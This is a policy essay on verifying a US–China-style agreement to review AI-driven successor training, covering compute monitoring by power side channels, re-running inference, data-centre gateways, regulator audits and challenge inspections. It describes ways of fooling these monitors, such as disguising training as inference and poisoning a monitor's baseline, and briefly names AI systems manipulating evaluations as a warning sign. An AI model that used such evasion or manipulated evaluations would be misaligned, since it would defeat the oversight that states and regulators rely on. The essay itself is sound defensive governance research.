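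Baker and colleagues propose low-compute tests of the whole record to make forgery harder. B could require random starting weights and a random order of training data, and check that each checkpoint remembers the data it saw most recently. They caution that these defences have had only limited testing. A random data order also does not work when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares the gradients, or the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and allows for harmless numerical variation. None of these methods can yet rule out forgery by a well-funded state.

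Inference is easier to check, even though its output varies. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and even without that randomness, small numerical differences can change an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with random choice switched off gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. In the paper's method, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so both should produce nearly the same text. More than 98% of tokens, the word fragments that models produce, matched exactly.

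Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether they could catch a provider that secretly ran a compressed version of the model. With 300 tokens, they could tell an honest provider's output from a dishonest one's with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The provider does no extra computing, because its ordinary output serves as the evidence. The method was worse at detecting a slight change in the randomness setting when one model ran on a mixture of chip types, because normal differences between the chips obscured the change.

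A mathematical proof that the computation was correct would save B from re-running it, but such proofs are currently extremely slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model. For another, generating and proving a 2,000-token answer would take around 41 days.

B also needs to know that A has not swapped the records since the work took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that makes a cryptographic commitment to all data entering or leaving a data centre. A keeps the data, and B can later demand any piece of it for checking in a secure facility. If A has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200), however much traffic there is. The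 gateway also rewrites the technical labels on each packet and adjusts its timing, so that A can't use them to send out hidden messages.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, but it does not stop the work itself. A successor could stay in the data centre and start developing the next model there without passing through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps inside the cluster to help with this. According to Baker and colleagues, however, a tap there could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, and nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that the chips ran only the declared code.

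### Recognising training from power use

Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

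They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates to a few of the model's weights with ordinary inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

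*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports similar success using readings from the chips' own sensors. The method was about 98% accurate, but it caught only 43% of the training in the hardest disguised case. A's software also controls those readings and could replay old ones.

Both methods had to learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used recordings of only permitted work, meaning inference and idling, and its monitor flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, an H200 alternated between inference and short bursts of hidden training. The monitor caught all 188 bursts counted in the result, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that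 rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. B would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from thousands of chips at once.

Kimpson also found a way to make the monitor miss hidden training. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed the best-hidden run entirely. The monitor still raised the alarm when Kimpson tested it with ordinary training, so an inspector would have concluded that it worked. B would have to closely supervise the making of the original recordings.

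Measuring the power use of a whole data centre would require fewer meters. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73% of observations, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. The power data was simulated, though, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector.

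B cannot tell whether training belongs to an approved run just by detecting it. Adding the approved run to the list of permitted patterns would make unapproved training harder to detect. Kimpson's monitor stopped flagging other training of the same kind when ordinary training made up 7% of the recordings it used to learn what was permitted. B would have to identify the run by re-running samples from its transcript.

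### What inspectors could use now

The oldest methods are the most ready to use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. According to the *Summary* of their report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, states could do this almost immediately with existing technology if they let each other's inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and distributed training could let many small sites train one model together.

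To show that no large training run took place, inspectors would first exclude sites that could not support one. At the other sites, they could limit the connections between chips. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and only slow links to everything else. The slow links would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the data that large training runs exchange. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and existing equipment would probably need only minor changes.

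This could work well for a promise to review. A could name a few data centres for approved training and accept slow links everywhere else. Few sites could then host a run that the regulator had refused, and B could concentrate its compute-intensive re-running on the named sites. B's power sensors would also be more useful at the other sites, because any large training there would be a violation.

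Most of the remaining technology is unfinished, and Scher and Thiergart expected much of it to need years of research.

| Part of the system | Stage reached | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, seals and cameras | Usable now | Permission to enter |
| Limits on links between chips | On paper, using slightly modified equipment | Monitoring to stop anyone adding faster links |
| Re-running inference | Working software; pilot under construction | A secure place to run secret models |
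| Re-running training | Small experiments | A test that a state cannot fool |
| Power sensors on single chips | Laboratory tests on an H200 | Tests on large clusters, against cheats who adapt |
| Power meters for whole data centres | Simulation | Data from a real site |
| Gateway for all traffic | On paper | A working device |
| Trustworthy logs from the chips themselves | Basic security features on sale | Chips that resist a state with physical access |

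The pilot in the table belongs to Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that also hosted the H200 chips used in experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on one rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. A more ambitious idea is to require several parties to approve a training run with cryptographic keys before it starts. B could then block a run as well as detect it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of this approach.

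The field is also very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people who mostly agreed on an outline. The checked state declares its work, devices in the data centre record evidence, and a sealed computing cluster compares the declaration with the evidence. But Cankaya found essentially nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. If that continues, Chinese officials would have to trust devices that their own experts did not help design.

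### What a balanced account leaves out

Suppose these problems are solved and B can account for 99.9% of the computing in A. If B finds no trace of the refused run, and every large run it finds is on the regulator's list of approvals, it can be fairly confident that developers submitted every qualifying run and obeyed the regulator's decisions. If A refused every qualifying run, B would need to know little else.

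A's regulator will approve some runs, however, and for those the account shows only that the work took place as declared, not whether anyone read the applications.

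## Auditing the regulator

State B could send auditors to State A's regulator to check whether its staff read the applications. The auditors would pull case files, question reviewers, and look for signs that a minister had overruled the reviewers. One weakness is that A's officials would have written most of what the auditors read. But an audit, unlike a power meter, examines whether the regulator reviews and restricts AI-driven training of successor models, which is what A promised.

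Auditing the regulator also keeps foreigners away from the models. To decide whether a thousand agents can safely train their successor, a reviewer may need the model's weights, the training code and the logs of earlier failures. These are the things A would least like B to have. A's own regulator can see them all. B's auditors need to know only that the reviewers saw them, what they did with them and what they concluded, so A could redact much of the technical detail. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that if an international body examined the most advanced companies directly, the monitoring itself would probably spread their techniques.

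Governments may also find an audit easier to accept, because their own officials still make every decision. Audits scale well, too. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, can examine the authorities that inspect airlines in its 193 member states, but it could not inspect every airline itself.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or AI projects. National regulators would still oversee companies. The new body would check whether each state had written common standards into its law and could reliably enforce them.

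In the version they sketch, the standards would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each frontier model above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU AI Act, and would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to its regulator before creating the model. The developer would also need a licence for itself, which would depend on its security and compliance record. A data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need one. Its operator could not sell computing to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training frontier models.

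This would give regulators the power to refuse training, which they lack today. The data-centre licence would provide A's regulator with a second source of information about training runs that nobody submitted for review.

Trade restrictions would give the certificates force. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states AI chips. A stronger version would certify only states that impose these bans. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each of the others would rather leave to somebody else. With this requirement, punishment would be the default, and a state would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it. But if one or two large markets left, others might follow. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian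 AI* that a few major players could start the scheme and let trade draw in the rest.

The threat is weaker between A and B. If they are the two leading AI powers and already restrict chip trade with each other, losing a certificate may not deter either. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a refused project could move to a military laboratory without affecting A's certificate.

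A state could also ask the new body to monitor its companies directly, which would save a small country the cost of building its own agency. Other states might also find this more convincing. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company and doubted that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be as credible. B may have similar doubts when A's own regulator inspects A's companies.

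### Agreeing what to check

Chinese researchers have helped to develop the general idea. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors and was published by the Safe AI Forum in November, discusses oversight-based verification as one of three complementary approaches, alongside proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It also considers how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. An auditor could find the claim "Two qualified reviewers tested the agents in every application before we decided" to be false, whereas "We take successor training seriously" is too vague to audit.

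Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two governments agree in advance on a list of early warning signs. Examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does autonomously, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs indicated that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

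Such a list would make an auditor's work much easier. Experts should agree more readily on whether a warning sign appeared on 3 March and the regulator had halted the run by 10 March than on whether a reviewer was right to think the run safe.

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) thinks that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, which makes them more like banks. Wagman calls for panels of public and private experts to assess both companies and states by real-world outcomes. Those that comply would get market access, and those that do not would face rising costs. The proposal is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Wagman considers far from perfect but credits with changing behaviour on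 a large scale without decades of treaty ratification.

### How the FATF separates laws from results

The FATF rates each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, assessors compare the country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations and rate it on each one, from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far it achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", from high to low. One outcome covers whether the authorities supervise banks closely enough given the risks, and another covers whether investigators pursue money laundering and courts punish it. The assessors, who are mostly officials from other countries, visit, question regulators and banks, and expect the country to demonstrate its results with cases and statistics. Member states debate the draft report before adopting it.

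The two sets of marks can differ widely. In April 2022 the FATF reviewed 120 countries and territories and found that 76% had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. When it came to finding out who really controls a company, 52% had the necessary laws but only 9% were effective at it. B could easily be wrong about how well A's regulator works if it read only A's statutes.

Even the effectiveness marks are expert opinions about something very hard to measure. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) notes that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations stay small and the preventive effect goes unmeasured. Wagman may be right that the system changed how banks and governments behave, but that doesn't show how much crime it prevented.

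### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

ICAO's auditors have an advantage over the FATF's, because they can compare their marks with accident rates. They break a state's safety oversight into eight elements, and according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, they worked through a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. Each answer is either satisfactory or not, and if the state can't produce enough evidence, the auditors record a failure. The score, called effective implementation (EI), is simple:

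EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A country that satisfies the auditors on 600 of the 750 questions that apply to it scores 80%. The global average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, based on 159 states. The table gives the averages for each element.

| Element of oversight | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
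| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Agencies, staffing and funding | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Over the decade, average scores rose by 9.6 points for the first five elements, which describe what a regulator has, but by only 3.7 points for the last three, which describe what it does. States seem to find it easier to build a regulator than to get it to act. In ICAO's western and central African region, the average score in 2024 was 82.6% for aviation law, which was above the world average, but 35.7% for resolving safety problems.

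ICAO also flags the worst failures as "significant safety concerns". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* defines these as failures of the state's oversight, not necessarily of any airline. At the end of 2024, nine were unresolved in six states, including Russia (ICAO, 2025).

Other countries can then act. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short. B could likewise run its own audit of A alongside an international one.

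Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect safety. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described an ICAO analysis that compared regions' accident rates with their failures in licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems, and called the relationship "extraordinarily strong". A later ICAO report, summarised in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, again found a correlation, using audits completed by the end of 2010. Neither result proves that better oversight prevented crashes, since richer regions probably have newer aircraft and better airports as well as better regulators. But the audits evidently measure more than paperwork. B would have no accident record for successor training to compare with its scores, and would not want to wait for accidents to provide one.

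Scores can also improve quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the country's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, after an ICAO team visited to check its corrections. That may well be real progress. ICAO wants states to improve, so it gave them more than eight months to study its latest questions and tells them each June which states it plans to audit the following year. A state that meant to deceive its auditors could use the same notice to decide what to stage.

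### An audit of training approvals

There is no precedent for auditing training approvals, but a sensible design would use the FATF's separate marks and ICAO's standard questions, and would give A much less warning than either body does.

Auditors would spend most of their time on cases, and the legal part should take only a few days. For the legal part, they would check whether the regulator can refuse a training run, whether a minister can overrule it, who can dismiss its head, and whether the regulator must give written reasons for its decisions.

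Suppose A's regulator approved 240 applications last year. It has given B a cryptographic commitment to every document in each file, made on the day the document was written. When the auditors arrive, A and B each choose a secret number and commit to it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to select a sample of files, so neither side can steer the choice. The regulator has an hour to hand over those files.

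The formula for sampling cans of plutonium also works for approval files. If 24 of the 240 approvals had no real review behind them, the auditors would need to draw 22 files for a 90% chance of including at least one. If the regulator had approved only three without real review, all for a favoured company, they would need to draw 129 for the same chance. They should therefore read every file from the few largest developers and sample the rest. If the threshold were so high that only six runs a year qualified, they could read every file. The auditors would also need several kinds of evidence to recognise a bad file once they had drawn it.

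Auditors would begin by checking whether the reviewers could have understood the application, whether they have trained models or tested agents themselves, and whether they own shares in the applicant or hope to work there soon. ICAO's standards cover similar ground, including training records, guidance on conflicts of interest, and pay high enough to keep qualified staff. An AI regulator may find it hard to offer such pay because it competes for staff with the companies it oversees.

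Staff time limits how much reviewing a regulator can do. Five reviewers have about 325 working days in a quarter, so if they handle sixty applications, each application gets at most 5.4 days of one person's time, before holidays and meetings. If a serious test of the agents takes one reviewer three weeks, the regulator can't have done one for every application. With two hundred reviewers, the limit is 217 days per application, which proves only that they had time to do the work. Auditors could compare the hours claimed with door records and with bills for the computing used in the tests.

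Conditions may be the most informative part of an approval. A regulator that really reviewed an application would often change it, perhaps by cutting the number of agents, requiring a human to approve each new experiment, or ordering a pause halfway through for more tests. Auditors can compare the run the company requested with the run the regulator allowed, and B can then check whether the evidence from A's data centres reflects the changes. If the regulator ordered a ten-day pause, the training transcript and the power records should both show it.

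The files should also record disagreement. Nobody yet knows how to judge these runs reliably, so sixty reviews without a single objection would be odd. Auditors should follow each objection through to the decision and find out what happened to the person who raised it. Some governments will not accept a rule that bars ministers from overruling reviewers. The audit standard could let ministers do so in writing, and auditors could count how often they did.

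Interviews are a check on all of this. The auditors should choose whom to interview, including junior staff, former staff, and company engineers who dealt with the regulator, and should see them alone. Detailed questions work better than general ones, because two reviewers who really spent a month on an application should separately remember which test kept failing and who asked to have it rerun. The auditors should also ask about applications that companies withdrew after an informal talk with the regulator.

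The audit ends with a blind second review. The auditors remove the decisions from twenty of A's past applications and ask a new panel what it would have decided. The panel may disagree with A's regulator only because it is more cautious, so it should also review twenty applications that B's regulator approved, without knowing which country each came from. Suppose it would have refused eight of A's and two of B's. If the two sets of applications were equally sound, chance would produce a gap at least that large against A only about 3% of the time. Hiding the country would take careful editing, and A could object that its companies had proposed more ambitious training runs. Repeating the technical tests as well would require a secure place to run A's models.

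### What a determined state could stage

A government that wanted to fool the auditors could fake some of this evidence much more easily than the rest.

| Evidence | How A could stage it | What would make staging harder |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, budget and staff | Pass the law and hire the people | Very little |
| Written assessments | Have an AI model write them as each case proceeds | Detailed interviews about randomly chosen files |
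| Hours worked | Pay reviewers to write reports that nobody uses | Bills and logs from outside the regulator |
| Refusals | Refuse projects that nobody wanted | Evidence that the applicant had reserved chips or hired staff |
| Dissent | Tell somebody to object | Checking whether objections ever changed a decision |
| Conditions | Impose only conditions that cost nothing | Comparing the terms with records of the run |
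| Interviews | Coach or threaten the staff | Choosing people and files on the same day; speaking to former staff abroad |
| Blind second review | Leave alarming facts out of the application | Comparing the application with the company's own records |

The evidence that is easiest to collect is also the easiest to stage. Conditions that seriously hold back a company's training are harder to fake. If A's regulator repeatedly makes its leading company delay or shrink a run, and the data centres show that the company did so, A has already made much of the sacrifice that honest regulation requires. I would give that evidence more weight than any number of well-written assessments.

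An audit could also miss failures that the regulator doesn't recognize in itself. Officials can come to defer to the industry they oversee without anyone telling them to, as happened in the regulation of the Boeing 737 MAX and of Japan's nuclear plants.

### What auditors could practise on

Parts of this audit could start with existing regulators, before any treaty. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China has built a system of mandatory registration and testing of models over the past four years. B's experts could ask to see how officials handled a sample of the resulting files. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines California's frontier AI law, which lets developers design their own safety practices but gives government bodies a role in verifying developers' claims. Auditors could study how well those bodies verify them. Neither system involves permission to train, so a trial would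 teach auditors more about access, translation and secrecy than about successor training.

A full audit would need a stronger regulator on each side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has yet combined the technical capacity to evaluate models with national-security authority and the other powers such a regulator would need.

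Independence is a further difficulty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law consistently. It calls true independence unrealistic there but considers competence, transparency and oversight plausible goals. Its precedent is China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because those inspectors have nuclear material to measure. China would probably fail an audit that required full independence. A requirement to record every political intervention in writing might be acceptable, but it would rely on officials to record the interventions they least wanted B to know about.

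### Soft marks and political ones

Peer assessors have reasons to be lenient. An official who writes a harsh report on another country this year may have to defend their own country's record next year, and both countries may prefer to tacitly agree to go easy on each other. A rival state, however, could rate another's regulator too harshly to justify abandoning the agreement or to win a concession on something else.

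Beijing and Washington each already have grounds for suspicion. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* explains that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington is not much reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider verifies. Existing bodies do not stay out of politics either. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, not because assessors had found new faults in its banks.

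Still, peer assessors sometimes give powerful countries bad marks. The FATF gave the United States in 2016 and China in 2019 its lowest effectiveness rating for preventing people from hiding behind companies. ICAO's list of unresolved safety concerns includes Russia. The United States and China both second experts long-term to ICAO's safety audit programme, so the two rivals already support a common system for auditing regulators. However, far less is at stake for them in aviation than in AI.

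The audit's design can reduce both kinds of bias. Yes-or-no questions are harder to bargain over than an overall grade, especially if the auditors have to cite the evidence for each answer. Officials from third countries could sit on the team and say so if B's account of a file was false. The agreement should also limit postponements. States asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's aviation security audits in 2022–2024, often at short notice, and a regulator could use an extra six months to hide its failures.

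B does not need a joint rating. If the official report calls A's regulator "largely effective" but B's auditors saw twelve approvals with no sign of testing, B can act on what its auditors saw. Diplomats can soften the published grade without changing what B knows, provided that B's auditors report to someone other than the diplomats who negotiated the agreement.

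## Declarations, on-site inspection and the right to challenge

Auditors who visit State A's regulator once a year don't observe it for the other fifty weeks, and A knows roughly when they are coming. Arms control has an older arrangement for the time between visits, in which each state declares what it has and does, and lets the other send inspectors at short notice to check any part of the declaration.

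State B does not have to believe State A's declaration when it arrives, because A can't tell which entry B will test, or when, and any false entry could be exposed for as long as it stands. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, worked this way. When American inspectors reached a Russian missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could keep the warheads covered, but had to give a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

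Suppose A's declaration has 200 entries, B tests 20 of them a year at random, and inspectors always recognise a false entry when they test it. If ten entries are false, B has a 66% chance of testing at least one of them within the year. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. A state that weighs average gains and losses will be deterred if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If state A has a 66% chance of getting caught, a penalty slightly more than half as large as what it gains by escaping detection is enough to deter it. At 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. Random checks alone would be a weak deterrent, because A might need only one or two false entries to hide a refused training run, and the gain could be the lead in AI.

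The right to challenge improves these odds because B can go straight to an entry that a satellite picture or an informant points to, rather than choosing at random. A therefore has to worry about every engineer who might talk. Without the right, B could only complain about what its intelligence suggested, and A could deny it.

### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has the most detailed rules for a challenge inspection. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. Its *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague provides the inspectors.

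The challenger sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 states. The request gives the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The challenger can withhold the exact location until just before the inspected state must receive notice. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour.

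The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and three-quarters of all members (31) vote to stop it. Neither the challenger nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands. Nobody on the team may be a national of the accused state or the challenging state, although the challenging state can send an observer if the accused state agrees. Within 12 hours of the landing, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.

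The two sides then negotiate the perimeter. The host can accept the line the challenger drew or, within 24 hours, propose a wider one. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing, and the parties have up to 72 more hours to agree. If they fail, the host's line becomes the official perimeter, but the host must still let inspectors inside the challenger's line within 108 hours of landing. With the 12 hours' notice, the host can have up to five days between learning of the inspection and admitting the inspectors. It has much less time at most declared plants, where it must get the team to the site within 24 hours of landing and let it in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

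Once inspectors are on site, the rules provide for managed access, which lets them answer a specific question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors enter only a limited number of buildings, which they choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

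The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. In the final version, due about ten days later, the team must state how much access it got, so a host can't obstruct the inspectors without leaving a record. The council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the challenger abused its right. A challenger that abused its right may have to pay some of the cost.

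British officials rehearsed challenge inspections at their own government's sites. According to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, they concluded that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when the host was too helpful. Trials in Britain and elsewhere used teams of about ten people, so Tucker's workshop considered a fictional inspection that needed thirty. In that scenario, the only two airlines flying to the country each had ten free seats a day, so a third of the team would have arrived a day late.

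### Who can stop an inspection

Other treaties make it easier to block an inspection, or avoid the question by giving each side a quota.

| Arrangement | What it takes to inspect | What it takes to stop the inspection | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | One member's request | 31 of 41 council members vote against | No known request |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on-site inspection | 30 of 51 council members vote in favour | 22 members decline to vote in favour | Treaty not in force |
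| New START, quota inspections | Notice, up to 18 times a year | A party stops cooperating | Regular use until 2020 |
| IAEA safeguards, special inspection | The agency's request and the state's consent | The state refuses | North Korea refused in 1993 |

The difference between the first two rows matters most when the state facing inspection has many friends. Under the test ban treaty, 22 council members who would rather not get involved can block an inspection by abstaining. Under the chemical treaty, the state's friends would need 31 governments to vote openly against the inspection within 12 hours.

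Under New START's quota, each side could inspect the other's bases without making an accusation. An American team could visit a base because of a suspicion, a rumour or simply because it was that base's turn, and the Russians could not tell which. This protected intelligence sources, but the system worked only while both governments cooperated. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

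The North Korean case shows how little a right to ask for an inspection can achieve by itself. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. The agency asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors did not get in, but a technical dispute about samples had become a public refusal, which other governments found much easier to understand and respond to.

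### A right that no state has used

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the nearly thirty years since the chemical treaty took effect. One possible explanation is that the right to request one deterred governments that might otherwise have cheated. Tucker describes the right as a "safety net" meant to discourage secret production as well as detect it. Nobody can count violations that did not happen, so deterrence may well have worked on many members.

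The other explanation is that states suspected cheating but still didn't request inspections. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser requested an inspection. Tucker's explanations are political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An inspection is also unlikely to find conclusive evidence, so an accuser may fail to convince others even when it is right.

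Syria is the strongest case against the deterrence reading. It joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by 2014. President Assad's government still went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). In April 2018 a coalition led by the United States responded with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have used its treaty right to request an inspection instead. Assad fell in December 2024. Inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

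In the war in Ukraine, members have used milder procedures. Ukraine (2026) counts more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used hazardous chemical munitions. After three OPCW visits, laboratories confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a riot-control agent that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. But according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW said its mandate was to determine whether the grenades were found along the front, not where they came from.

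Inspectors could ask more in a challenge inspection, but RUSI, a British defence institute, explains in *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* that an inspection at the front would need a ceasefire and political support from both sides, which all but rules it out. Members can also demand a written explanation within ten days. They did this after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, and according to RUSI they were still waiting for a credible answer in late 2024.

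Paralysis fits the known cases better than deterrence does. If deterrence alone explained why the right to challenge goes unused, there would have been few serious accusations, but there have been many. Disuse may also weaken whatever deterrence exists, because a potential violator can see that even governments convinced of a violation do not invoke the right.

Unlike most members of the chemical treaty, B would be a great power with a direct interest in A's training runs, so it would probably be less afraid to accuse. But it would have more to fear from retaliation, because if it demanded entry to A's best data centre, A could demand entry to B's the next day.

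### Inspections without an accusation

In June 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published a proposal for getting around this reluctance, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They produced the analysis during a two-day research event, and it describes what states have agreed to, not necessarily what worked.

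In the database's two-state treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members use such inspectors 47.4% of the time. If A and B followed the usual practice for two states, they would therefore send their own inspectors. Under the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. All ten of the database's promises not to interfere with national technical means, such as satellites, also come from two-state treaties.

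Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a larger AI treaty with its own inspectorate. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, so verification shouldn't depend on one state being willing to accuse another. They propose that an anomaly in the computing data trigger an inspection automatically. For instance, A and B might agree that inspectors go in whenever more than 2,000 chips at a site show signs of training and no approved run is under way there.

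The threshold would have to be high enough to filter out false alarms from power sensors. A and B could also add triggers that cover the regulator's conduct, such as an approval issued within two days of the application, a week without the promised cryptographic commitments, or a pause that the regulator ordered but never appeared in the power records.

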